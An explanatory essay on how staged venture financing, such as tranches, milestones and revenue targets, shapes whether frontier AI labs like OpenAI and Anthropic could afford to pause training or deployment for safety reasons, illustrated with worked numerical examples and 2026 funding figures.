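# Staged Venture Financing and a Frontier AI Lab's Freedom to Pause

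## Pausing, and how frontier labs are financed

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. For most of their history, both have spent more than they earned. Investors have covered the gap in steps, reassessing the company before each new payment, which finance researchers call staged financing. A lab may find that it should stop training or selling a model because it is dangerous. Whether the lab can stop depends on its contracts and cash as well as its intentions.

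A hypothetical lab has $12 billion in the bank. It spends $3 billion a month and takes in $1 billion from customers, so its money will last six months. An investor has agreed to pay another $10 billion when the lab releases its next model, which is due in four weeks. The lab's testers find that the model can break into a power company's control systems unaided, and the engineers ask for three months to fix it.

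If the lab waits, it has $6 billion left at the end of those three months and still has not received the $10 billion. By pausing, it loses the sales that the new model would have brought in, receives the instalment late, and is in a weaker position in any bargaining that follows. The $6 billion it spent in the meantime is not a loss from pausing, because it would have paid the same salaries and computer rental anyway. The power company's customers gain most from the delay and bear none of the losses; who does bear them depends on the investor. If the investor agrees to wait, the lab suffers little beyond three months of worry. If the investor walks away, the lab has to sell shares to somebody else in a hurry, probably at a lower price, and its existing shareholders, including staff, end up owning less of it. If nobody buys, the lab's suppliers go unpaid.

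### Kinds of pause

People use "pause" for several different things, and they cost different amounts.

A training pause stops the development of new models while the existing ones stay on sale. The lab keeps its current revenue but may lose later revenue, because customers can move to a rival with a better model. OpenAI's recent sales suggest how quickly this can matter. Its annualised revenue was roughly $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that attributes this partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model. This evidence covers only one model and relies on anonymous sources, and OpenAI replies that its business with companies doubled in the third quarter.

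A deployment hold delays, restricts or withdraws a model's release. Withdrawing a model that customers already pay for cuts revenue the same day. Delaying an unreleased model costs only the sales it would have made, but a lab that has promised investors those sales will fall short of what it promised.

A general slowing has no clear start or end. The lab trains and releases models at a lower pace, and its revenue grows more slowly instead of falling. One lab can do this alone, or several can agree to do it so that each loses less to rivals. If a government orders a stop, the effect on revenue depends on what the order covers, and the lab's willingness to bear the cost matters little. Financing therefore affects a lab's choices mainly when the lab would have to call the pause itself.

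### The right to pause and the freedom to pause

Few people doubt that a lab's board may legally call a pause. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, gives that purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty gives the board good grounds for putting safety ahead of a quarter's sales. The company has also warned investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, goes further in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid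 AI safety concerns* (2026), saying that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves.

A lab has practical freedom to pause when the people in charge would accept the consequences of pausing. A tenant with no savings has the right to quit a job but lacks the practical freedom to do so, because they couldn't pay the rent. Practical freedom is a matter of degree, and it depends on the length and kind of pause. The same lab might easily pause training for two weeks but be unable to take its main product off sale for a year.

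Whether a lab pauses is an imperfect guide to how free it was to do so. A lab may pause at a ruinous cost because its leaders think the danger of continuing is worse, and a lab with plenty of money may carry on because it prefers to.

### The vocabulary of a financing

A *round* is one sale of new shares on common terms. It sets a price per share and so a valuation for the whole company, quoted either "pre-money" (before the new cash goes in) or "post-money" (after it). OpenAI's round of March 2026 has been reported both ways. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, gives the company's last private valuation as $730 billion, while OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new capital and a valuation of $852 billion. The $730 billion is pre-money, and adding the $122 billion gives the post-money $852 billion. Investors in the round bought 122/852 of the company,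 or about 14 per cent. The $1.5 trillion valuation that OpenAI hoped for in September 2026 was roughly double the pre-money figure but only 76 per cent above the post-money one.

Venture investors usually buy *preferred shares*. Their holders are paid before ordinary shareholders if the company is sold or closes, and they can normally veto some large decisions. *When Everyone Wants In*, the law firm Goodwin's account of recent deals, describes founders of the most sought-after AI companies limiting these vetoes and keeping control of the board, though it adds that this happens only in a small part of the market. Elsewhere the usual terms still favour investors.

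A *tranche* is one instalment of an investment that both sides have already agreed. Goodwin describes some first financings that combine two rounds in one contract, which sets a higher price for the second tranche. A *milestone* is an event or target, such as a product launch or a level of revenue, that the company must reach before the investor pays a tranche. A *covenant*, common in loan agreements, is a contractual promise to do, avoid or maintain something, such as a minimum cash balance. If the company breaks it, the other side has a remedy.

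When investors pay in tranches, a lab may have received less money than the announced size of its round. OpenAI described its $122 billion as "committed capital", which means investors had promised to pay it. The company also had a credit line of about $4.7 billion, undrawn when the round closed.

*Runway* is how long a company can pay its bills from the money it holds and earns. Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, and a source familiar with its finances told her that it has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last a little under three years at the 2026 rate, but the rate is unlikely to hold steady. The payments news site The Paypers reports that OpenAI has projected a burn of $85 billion for 2028, which would use up the same sum in about eighteen months.

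### From donations to chip makers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and at first relied on about $130 million in donations, which was too little for the computing power its researchers wanted. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' returns and took $1 billion from Microsoft, whose cloud service also ran its models. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 OpenAI had raised about $64 billion in total and was valued at about $500 billion, against reported commitments of $1.4 trillion for data centres by 2033. In the March round, investors promised nearly twice what it had raised before. Amazon, the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank anchored the round, and Microsoft took part again.

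Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their company in 2021, with a first round of $124 million. It also took investment from companies that own data centres. Amazon had committed $8 billion by the end of 2024, and Google agreed to put in a further $1 billion in January 2025. Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the offering closed the next day. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). On the day the offering closed, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares privately at the same price. All seven make chips or run data centres, so much of their investment may come back to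 firms like them as orders, under contracts that can continue through a pause. Their shares carry no votes except where the law requires one.

Anthropic did not need the listing to keep operating. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the AI writer Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. The offering and the private sale together add $117.6 billion before fees, which would bring cash on hand to nearly $250 billion if the balance had not otherwise changed. But Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and he expects it to need more.

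In the autumn, Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026, and investors approached the company about a private round at a $1.2 trillion valuation. By the end of September, it was seeking $30 billion (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI hopes to raise $30B in new funding round*). In early November it had raised $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), the company cut its target to $20 billion and its minimum valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion because too few investors came forward. On 4 December the smaller round was still open, and OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027.

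The reasons investors gave were financial. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, cites *Financial Times* reporting that they disliked how fast the company was spending and how opaque its accounts were. The company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest quarter. In September it told investors that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Neither Landymore nor Forlini mentions fear of a safety pause among the reasons. Even at the lower price, OpenAI's valuation is well above the $852 billion of March, so investors have lowered the valuation it hoped for without reducing the value of earlier shareholders' stakes.

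### Why a stock listing does not settle the matter

Venture investors can refuse to pay the next instalment. Shareholders in a listed company can only sell their shares to someone else, not get their money back from the company. In that respect, a listing makes a lab freer to pause. Anthropic's $91.6 billion is not conditional on any milestone.

But a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills ahead of it may well have to sell more shares or borrow, and if it sells shares, the market price determines how much of the company it must give up for each dollar. The price also determines what employees' shares are worth. It changes daily and in public, whereas a private company's valuation changes only when somebody negotiates a deal. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, written when Anthropic first filed in June 2026, observes that momentum matters "at the margins" to investors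 who will mostly hold all the big AI companies anyway, and that Anthropic's public benefit status could lead some of them to value the shares lower. OpenAI also appears to see a drawback in listing. When it filed its own confidential draft that month, it said in a statement quoted by the business site Verdict that some of the things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but it did not name them.

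### The argument in four premises

The argument that financing takes away a lab's practical freedom to pause has four steps. Each could be false, and different evidence would disprove each one.

1. *The lab needs money it does not yet hold.* Accounts showing that cash and customers' payments would cover every bill for the length of a pause, without new shares or loans, would refute this. The answer may differ between the two labs, and between a pause of a month and one of two years.

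2. *That money depends on growth or progress.* OpenAI describes its business in these terms: more computing power makes better models, which bring better products, more revenue and more cash to reinvest. Anthropic's filing, on Mowshowitz's reading, goes as far as warning that it will lose to rivals unless its AI helps to build the next AI. Against the premise would count contracts that oblige investors to pay on a fixed date whatever the lab has achieved, or investors who go on funding a lab that has stopped growing.

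3. *A pause would put that money at risk.* The clearest refutation would be a lab that paused and then raised money on the terms it would have got anyway. Nobody can observe those other terms directly, so the evidence will be indirect, and the pauses of 2026 supply some of it. Investors might even welcome a pause that prevents a costly accident. A short training pause and a withdrawn product need separate answers here.

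4. *The loss would weigh enough with those in charge to deter them.* This fails if the people with the power to pause do not bear the loss, or bear it and accept it, which makes voting rights and personal shareholdings part of the evidence. Altman's words about safety count for something, but words are cheap. Putting off a listing is dearer, and in Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, he explains the delay partly by the work that safety and alignment will require. OpenAI also cut its revenue figure that month, which would have been a reason to wait in any case.

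If all four hold, the lab is not practically free to pause. If any one fails, so does the argument, but its conclusion could still be true for another reason. For example, a lab with enough money for ten years might refuse to stop because it expects a competitor to carry on. Mowshowitz finds something similar in Anthropic's filing. The company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

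## Why investors release money in stages

A hypothetical project needs $1 billion now and another $4 billion in a year. It has a 30 per cent chance of producing something worth $15 billion and a 70 per cent chance of producing nothing. Ignoring interest, an investor who pays the whole $5 billion at the start can expect 0.3 × $15 billion = $4.5 billion back. That is an average loss of $0.5 billion, so the investor should refuse.

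If the investor instead holds back the $4 billion until the first year's work has shown whether the project will succeed, the investor still spends the first $1 billion. In the 30 per cent of cases that turn out well, the investor pays $4 billion more and receives $15 billion. In the rest, the investor pays nothing more. The average result is 0.3 × 11 − 1, a gain of $2.3 billion. The project and its odds are the same as before, so the whole improvement of $2.8 billion comes from not spending the $4 billion in the 70 per cent of cases where the project fails.

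Finance researchers call this right to stop paying an *abandonment option*. In the example, the investor makes a profit only because the second payment depends on good news, and nobody would fund the project without that condition. This makes it plausible that a lab's money depends on growth or progress, which is the argument's second premise.

Dahiya and Ray (2012), in *Staged investments in entrepreneurial financing*, argue that staging is efficient because it lets investors sort good projects from bad by dropping ventures with poor early returns. Their model also implies that investors should put more money into later rounds than into earlier ones. A frontier lab would then receive its biggest payments when its models are most capable, which is probably also when its testers are most likely to find something alarming.

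Paying early has advantages too. Roth (2018), in *Flexibility Versus Agency*, points out that money in the bank reassures employees, who may accept lower wages in return for job security, and makes suppliers and customers easier to deal with. But investors can rarely get unspent cash back when the news turns bad, and the founder may spend it on comforts or pet projects. In Roth's model, most of the money should come late if the news that arrives in the meantime is very informative, and at the start if it is uninformative.

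Investors seem to monitor companies more closely when they have more to learn about them. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) examined a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with fewer tangible assets, higher research spending, and higher market values relative to the accounting value of their assets. If a company fails, investors can sell its factory, but they can't recover much from its abandoned research. Investors also kept the option to stop funding companies that were unlikely to go public.

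A frontier lab resembles the companies that Gompers found investors monitored most closely. It spends heavily on research, and most of its value depends on what people expect it to do later. But the study is three decades old, and the companies in it were tiny compared with OpenAI. It also compares industries, so it cannot show how an investor treats a company that stops work for safety reasons.

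### When the founder can reopen the deal

Investors may hold money back even from a project they expect to succeed. Neher (1999), in *Staged Financing*, finds that funding a profitable venture all at once may be impossible because the founder cannot make a binding promise not to renegotiate the terms afterwards.

Suppose investors put in $5 billion in return for a claim worth $6 billion, and only the founder can finish the work. Once the company has spent the money, the founder can threaten to leave unless the investors accept $2 billion instead. If the half-built project would sell for only $1 billion without the founder, they will take the $2 billion. Investors who foresee this won't put in the $5 billion, so a venture that would have made both sides richer doesn't happen.

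Staging weakens the founder's threat to leave. A small first payment pays for something that would keep some value without the founder, such as equipment or software. Because the investors could sell it, it serves as collateral for the second payment, which in turn adds to the collateral for the third. As a result, the founder never has a large sum to bargain over that isn't backed by collateral.

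To investors, a pause can look much like the founder's threat. If a lab stops work soon after the money arrives and then asks for more time and cash, it is doing what it would do to get better terms. The lab may have an entirely different reason, but the investors have only its word for that.

Investors can also abuse their position. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, observe that when existing investors refuse to join a later round, other investors treat this as a strong negative signal and will probably stay away, so the refusal usually closes the company. This power lets existing investors demand a larger share of the company in return for continuing to invest, and a founder who expects this will put in less effort.

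Fluck and colleagues had to solve their model numerically, so their results may not hold for values they didn't try. Over a wide range of the values they did try, a single dominant investor did better by paying everything upfront than by paying in stages. But staging always did better when new investors joined the later round on competitive terms. A lab that wants to pause is therefore safer with several possible backers than with only one, even a friendly one.

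### Learning from a lack of results

Bergemann and Hege (1997), in *Venture Capital Financing, Moral Hazard, and Learning*, start from a project whose quality nobody knows. If it is good, it has some chance *p* of succeeding in each period that it receives money. If it is bad, it never succeeds. Each period without success should make everyone more pessimistic, by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

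new belief = α(1 − p) / [α(1 − p) + (1 − α)]

Here α is the previous belief that the project is good. Suppose (again with made-up numbers) that the investor starts with a belief of 50 per cent, a good project has a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the investor pays $1 billion per period, and success is worth $25 billion. After one period without success the belief falls to 44 per cent, after two to 39 per cent, after six to 21 per cent and after seven to 17 per cent. Another payment is worthwhile if α × 0.2 × $25 billion is at least $1 billion, so α must be at least 20 per cent. The investor should therefore make up to seven payments before giving up.

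The investor cannot see what the founder does with the money. A founder who could pocket $1 billion will do honest work only if they expect to earn at least $1 billion from it. The investor also needs to expect $1 billion back, so each payment must generate $2 billion of expected value. If the two sides negotiate one payment at a time, funding stops when the belief drops below 40 per cent, which happens after two payments instead of seven.

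A long-term contract can keep the project going for longer, because the investor can take a bigger share of any early success and use it to subsidise later periods. Bergemann and Hege show that funding may still end too soon. A founder who secretly diverts the first $1 billion knows that the project hasn't been tried yet, and so still gives it a 50 per cent chance of being good. The investor thinks that a real attempt has failed, and has lowered its estimate to 44 per cent. The longer the funding is due to last, the more the founder can gain from this deception, and the more the investor must give up to prevent it.

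A lab that pauses for safety reasons would have the same private optimism, but for an honest reason. Its engineers have not tried and failed, so they have no reason to lose confidence. If an investor sees only that two periods have passed without the promised model, their confidence would fall to 39 per cent and they would stop funding the lab. If they knew that training had stopped, and why, their confidence should not change at all.

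Bergemann and Hege explain why investors tie payments to intermediate results. A founder who must produce the first result before receiving more money has less reason to put off the work. The same rule penalises a lab that delays for a good reason, unless the contract makes an exception.

### Making the results look better

A founder who fears losing the next payment can also make short-term performance look better than it is, which lowers the chance that the investor will close the project. Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, call this window dressing. Their 1997 working paper, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt*, states that the founder will always do this if the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

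The proposed remedy for misleadingly good results is a convertible security, which lets the investor either keep a lender's fixed claim or exchange it for shares in the company. Suppose an investor has lent $5 billion and may exchange the loan for 60 per cent of the shares. If the company turns out to be worth $15 billion and the investor hasn't converted, the investor collects $5 billion and the founder keeps $10 billion. If the investor has converted, the investor's shares are worth $9 billion and the founder's only $6 billion. Flattering results therefore make the investor less likely to close the project but more likely to convert. With the right terms, the founder expects to lose more from conversion than to gain from the lower risk of closure, and so reports honestly.

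In a frontier lab, window dressing might mean rushing a demonstration, launching early or, most dangerously, leaving a worrying test result out of the report to investors. The convertible shares that venture investors normally buy discourage window dressing because good-looking results make investors more likely to convert, which leaves the founder worse off. This deterrent may be weak in a company as valuable as OpenAI or Anthropic. If investors already expect to convert, one more flattering result hardly changes the odds, so the founder loses little by producing it.

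Whether staging makes manipulation worse overall is disputed. *Entrepreneurial manipulation with staged financing* (Yung, 2019) finds that staging can lead to either more or less manipulation than paying all at once. In Yung's model, the founder's conduct in early rounds also carries over into later ones, so the habits a lab forms when it is small matter more than they might seem to.

### What an investor can infer from a pause

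In a variant of the earlier project, which still needs $1 billion now and $4 billion later, the investor can no longer see after the first year whether the work has succeeded. The investor can see only whether the lab carries on as planned or announces a safety pause.

Suppose that 20 per cent of sound projects run into a real danger and pause. Suppose also that 60 per cent of failing projects claim to have paused for safety, because that sounds better than admitting failure. Both percentages are inventions. Out of 100 projects, the investor would face the following:

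| | Sound | Failing | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Announce a pause | 6 | 42 | 48 |
| Carry on | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Only 6 of the 48 projects that announce a pause are sound, so the chance of success falls from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent. The second payment is $4 billion and would return just under $1.9 billion on average (0.125 × $15 billion), so the investor stops funding these projects. Among the projects that carry on, the chance of success rises to 46 per cent, and the investor makes the second payment.

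The result depends on the assumption that labs announce pauses in 60 per cent of failing projects and 20 per cent of sound ones. If the rate were 20 per cent for both, the investor would learn nothing from a pause. The chance of success would stay at 30 per cent, the second payment would be worth $4.5 billion, and the investor would make it. If the rate for sound projects stayed at 20 per cent, the investor would withhold the second payment once the rate for failing projects exceeded about 24 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is a guess about how readily failing labs would lie, and frontier labs have paused too rarely for anyone to check it.

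The result also depends on the starting odds. If 70 per cent of projects were sound, the same behaviour would lower the chance of success after a pause to 44 per cent, and the investor would still pay. A company with tens of billions of dollars in annual sales has better odds than 30 per cent. The example therefore fits a young lab that depends on one unproven model much better than it fits OpenAI or Anthropic, whose investors can look at years of products and customers.

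Investors lose from this confusion too. Each of the six sound projects that paused would have returned $15 billion on a further investment of $4 billion, a net gain of $11 billion. The lost gains average $0.66 billion across all 100 projects. An investor should be willing to pay up to that much per project for a reliable way to tell real pauses from false ones, such as independent verification.

It's hard to say where such a market would settle. A sound lab that expects to lose its funding if it pauses has a reason to keep quiet about a danger, and if fewer sound labs pause, investors have more reason to see a pause as a sign of failure. But failing labs would also have less reason to claim a safety pause once the claim stopped bringing in money, and they might go back to exaggerating their results.

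### Sound companies that lose their funding

A lab could run out of money even if it convinced every investor that its pause was real. In *Financing Risk and Innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017) study *financing risk*, the danger that a healthy company will lose its funding even though nothing about the company has changed.

In their model, a company needs the same sum for each attempt at some goal. An attempt can end in failure, in the sale of the company, or in a need for another round. Today's investor therefore has to guess whether others will pay for that next round. If they probably won't, a buyer can see that the company has no other option and will offer less for it. That makes the company worth less now, so today's investor may be right to refuse, and the expectation that nobody will invest can be self-fulfilling.

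Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf draw their graphs for a company that needs 100 units of money per round, with a 50 per cent chance of a sale and a 20 per cent chance of failure. A buyer pays 300 when funding is available and 100 when it isn't. Each state of the market has an 80 per cent chance of lasting into the next period, and investors require a return of 10 per cent. By their formula, the investment is worth about 23 more than it costs in a good market and about 35 less in a bad one, so the company gets funding only in the good market. Stronger companies get funding in both markets and weaker ones in neither.

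A richer investor doesn't protect a company from losing its funding unless that investor has committed to keep funding it. Without a commitment, an investor with plenty of cash faces the same poor prospects as everyone else when each payment falls due, and makes the same decision. An investor could avoid this by dedicating enough money to fund the company indefinitely from the returns. At a 10 per cent return per period, a company that needs $5 million per period requires a backer with $50 million. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, which by the same arithmetic would require $450 billion. This estimate is crude because OpenAI's burn changes from year to year, but very few investors could dedicate a sum like that. A lab inside a large and profitable company, as Google DeepMind is inside Alphabet, has much less reason to fear losing its funding.

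An investor could instead promise to keep funding a company through a bad market. The ideal contract would oblige the investor to pay if the market had collapsed but not if the project had failed. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf doubt that anyone can write such a contract, because a court may be unable to tell a market collapse from a project failure. The investor would then have to fund failures too, which costs most where experiments are expensive and likely to fail. Tranches tied to milestones solve part of the problem, since they commit the investor to pay a company that meets its milestones even in a bad market. But they rarely cover more than one future financing. If a lab paused for safety, a court would also have to distinguish the pause from a market collapse or a project failure.

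A pause can also delay fundraising, and the market may turn bad in the meantime. In the example behind the graphs, a good market has a 20 per cent chance of turning bad each period, so a company that puts off fundraising by one period runs that risk even if investors believe everything it tells them. A lab that raised its money before the pause avoids this risk for as long as the money lasts.

### When investors should stop a project, and when they should wait

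Staging can make a lab safer. Fluck and colleagues remark that founders are usually happy to keep spending other people's money while there is any chance of success. A founder with the full $5 billion in the bank could ignore the testers and finish a dangerous product. An investor who still holds $4 billion can prevent that. Giving labs more money upfront would make it easier for careful managers to pause, but also for reckless ones to continue.

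An investor has a financial reason to stop only if it expects to lose money itself. If the finished $15 billion product were certain to cause $20 billion of damage, but the company had to pay for only $2 billion of it, the investor would receive $13 billion for a $4 billion payment and would go ahead. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the investor would expect to lose money and would stop. Staging therefore works as a safety check mainly where the law or customers make the company pay for accidents.

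Abandoning projects quickly is not always the most profitable choice, either. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) finds that the best way to encourage managers to innovate is to tolerate or even reward early failure and pay well for long-term success. He suggests share options that managers can't cash in for years, generous severance payments and some protection from dismissal. *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* reports a laboratory experiment in which participants explored more under terms that combined tolerance for early failure with rewards for long-term success.

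Investors differ in how patient they are. In *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, Tian and Wang measured patience by how long venture investors kept funding companies that eventually failed. Companies with more patient backers were more innovative after going public. This research concerns failed experiments, not dangerous ones, and founders may have picked patient investors because the work was going to be difficult. Still, it suggests that venture investors don't always leave at the first delay. An investor who can wait through a failed experiment can presumably wait three months for a safety fix, at least if the lab can show that the fix is real.

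### Whether plentiful capital changes the answer

OpenAI and Anthropic have raised far more than any venture-backed company in Gompers's sample. If someone else will always fund the next round, one investor's option to abandon the company hardly matters, and the second premise looks weak.

But money can be plentiful because investors expect growth. *Venture Capital Booms and Startup Financing*, by Janeway, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, reviews research on how booms and busts can affect which companies venture investors fund and on what terms. In the model of financing risk, investors always have enough capital for every project worth funding, yet companies still lose funding when expectations change. The model even favours smaller payments in good times, because an investor who is confident the next round will happen can pay a little and wait for results. A boom could therefore leave a company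 with less cash and more need to impress investors soon.

The two leading labs have not followed that pattern. Their cash gives them time that a smaller company would lack. The effect of faltering growth is less clear. OpenAI had to shrink its autumn round while its revenue was flat, though investors' complaints about its spending and accounts also played a part. If OpenAI is a guide, a lab can still raise money after a disappointing few months, but less of it and at a lower price. A year without a new model would be a much harder test than two months of flat revenue with every product still on sale.

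## Milestones that unlock further money

A lab that will need another $5 billion in a year can wait and sell shares in a new round, at whatever price investors will then pay, or it can persuade an investor to promise the money today as a tranche. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Strömberg, 2003), a study of venture capital contracts, makes the same distinction, on the grounds that the price and terms of a new round are not yet set.

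For a lab that wants to pause, a tranche can be safer than a new round. An investor who has promised a tranche must pay once the lab meets the conditions, however nervous that investor has become, but can refuse to join a new round for any reason, including a vague suspicion about why the lab has stopped. The tranche helps only if the lab can meet the conditions while it is paused.

A lab that misses a milestone doesn't receive new money, but it can lose something it already has if it breaks a covenant. In one contract that Kaplan and Strömberg studied, the milestone was a projected level of revenue, and investors paid out the rest of their money when the company reached it. Other contracts worked more like covenants. One gave investors three more board seats if the company's net worth fell below a threshold, and another let them make the company buy back their shares if its earnings fell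 too low. A training pause might help a lab keep a promise about earnings, because the lab can spend less on research while its sales continue, but taking a product off sale would make that promise harder to keep.

### How often investors hold money back

Kaplan and Strömberg obtained the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 American companies between 1986 and 1999. In almost 73 per cent of the investments, some payment or right depended on a later event. The figure falls to 52.6 per cent if one excludes a very common term under which founders lose some of their shares if they leave.

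Investors held back promised money much less often, in 14.6 per cent of all financings and 20.4 per cent of companies' first venture rounds. The median investment was $4.5 million, and the median payment at closing was $3.6 million. In two extreme cases, investors paid only 5 per cent at the start.

The most common condition for releasing the rest of the money was that the company take some action, such as hiring a chief executive or starting to develop new facilities. Such conditions appeared in 8.9 per cent of the financings, compared with 4.2 per cent for financial results and 3.3 per cent for other results, such as a patent or a completed clinical test. A lab could hire a chief executive during a pause without much trouble, but time limits would be more of a problem. About 55 per cent of the contingencies, excluding those about founders' shares, had a fixed time horizon, typically 12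 to 18 months. A three-month pause would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that time.

In a smaller sample of 67 companies, Kaplan and Strömberg (2002), in *Characteristics, Contracts, and Actions*, also read the memos that investors wrote for their partners before each deal. Investors tended to use milestones when they were worried about something inside the company, such as the quality of its managers. When they were worried about something outside it, such as competition or the size of the market, they tended to leave less time between rounds. Kaplan and Strömberg prefer the explanation that founders know more than investors about what goes on inside the company. A dangerous test result is also inside information, so if the pattern holds for frontier labs, investors who fear being misled about a pause would probably ask for more milestones.

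The contracts came from venture firms the researchers already knew, and the sums were thousands of times smaller than in a frontier lab's deals. The contracts are better evidence of which terms are possible than of how common those terms are at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### When milestones replace new rounds

Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, studied 464 financing rounds in 290 German companies between 1991 and 2004. About 70 per cent of the financings were staged. Of these, 59 per cent relied only on new rounds, 17 per cent only on milestones, and 24 per cent on both. They counted a deal as using milestones if at least 20 per cent of the money depended on them. They may have overstated the use of rounds, because they also counted later rounds that nobody had planned at the start.

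The share of staged deals that relied on milestones alone rose from 7 per cent before 1998 to 24 per cent after 2000. The early figure is unreliable because it represents just three deals.

Investors and founders were more likely to rely on milestones alone when the company had no other obvious source of money and so had little bargaining power in a new round. In the published version of their paper, Bienz and Hirsch (2011) interpret setting fuller conditions in advance as protection against an investor who would exploit that weakness.

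The work also had to be predictable enough for someone to write the milestones down. Companies just starting to develop a product often combined milestones with new rounds, because nobody could specify every later step in advance. Their milestones tended to be technical, such as a working prototype. Companies that already had customers were more likely to have financial milestones, such as minimum sales.

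The bargaining argument implies that OpenAI and Anthropic should have little need for milestones, because they have many possible investors. Yet Amazon and Google have tied tens of billions of dollars to milestones. One likely reason is that both also sell computing power to the labs, and so have a commercial interest in how much the labs buy. The predictability argument fits the two labs better, since a company with years of sales can agree to a revenue target, but a lab can hardly promise in advance how long it will take to make a dangerous model safe.

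### Google's revenue targets for Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus describes a March 2026 agreement under which Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and promised up to $20 billion more. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms from the October filing. Anthropic can ask for the additional money until December 2030 if it meets revenue targets for the preceding twelve months and certain conditions in its computing agreements with third parties. Google can defer the part that depends on revenue. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, and by 30 June it had drawn none of the $20 billion.

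April news reports widely put Google's conditional promise at $30 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) also gives $30 billion, based on the contracts attached to Anthropic's filing. A payment in May probably explains the difference. Anthropic said that the round it announced that month included $15 billion already promised by large cloud companies, $5 billion of it from Amazon. If the other $10 billion came from Google, $20 billion of Google's $30 billion would remain.

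Amazon's accounts follow the same pattern. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026), Amazon reported that its $5 billion purchase in the May round left $15 billion remaining of a $20 billion facility. If Google's share of the May round came out of its $30 billion conditional commitment, Google paid a third of that commitment within about two months.

The remaining sum may have shrunk again since then. Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, and every dollar it spent would reduce the facility by a dollar. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026) reports that Google had not used the option as of the 2 November filing. Later that month, Google took part in the $26 billion private sale of shares. If it used the option there, between $10 billion and $20 billion of the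 facility is left, and Anthropic would have exchanged some conditional money for the same amount in cash with no revenue target attached.

A revenue target covering the preceding twelve months reacts slowly to a pause, as Anthropic's sales illustrate. EconoTimes puts Anthropic's revenue at $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and $16.3 billion for the first six, which leaves about $17 billion for July to September. Anthropic (2026) put its annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025, so its revenue for the last quarter of that year was probably no more than about $2.2 billion. Its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 was therefore about $35 billion.

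Suppose that Anthropic had paused from October to December 2026, and that its revenue would otherwise have stayed at $17.0 billion a quarter. Its twelve-month revenue would have been as follows, in billions of dollars:

| What happens from October to December 2026 | Twelve months to December 2026 | Twelve months to September 2027 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training stops, all products stay on sale | 50.2 | 67.8 |
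| Products that bring in half the revenue are withdrawn | 41.7 | 59.3 |
| All products are withdrawn | 33.2 | 50.9 |

If Anthropic stops training but keeps selling its existing models, its twelve-month sales figure still rises by about 40 per cent by December, because a quarter with about $2 billion in sales drops out and one with $17 billion replaces it. The company would appear to be growing fast even though its quarterly sales were flat. Delaying an unreleased model would have the same effect. Even if Anthropic sold nothing for three months, the twelve-month figure would fall by only about $2 billion.

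Most of the damage comes later, because three months without sales would stay in the twelve-month figure for a year. By September 2027, they would leave that figure a quarter lower than if only training had stopped. The table probably understates the losses from both kinds of pause, because some customers may leave for a rival with a better model after a training pause, and not all customers will come back after a withdrawal.

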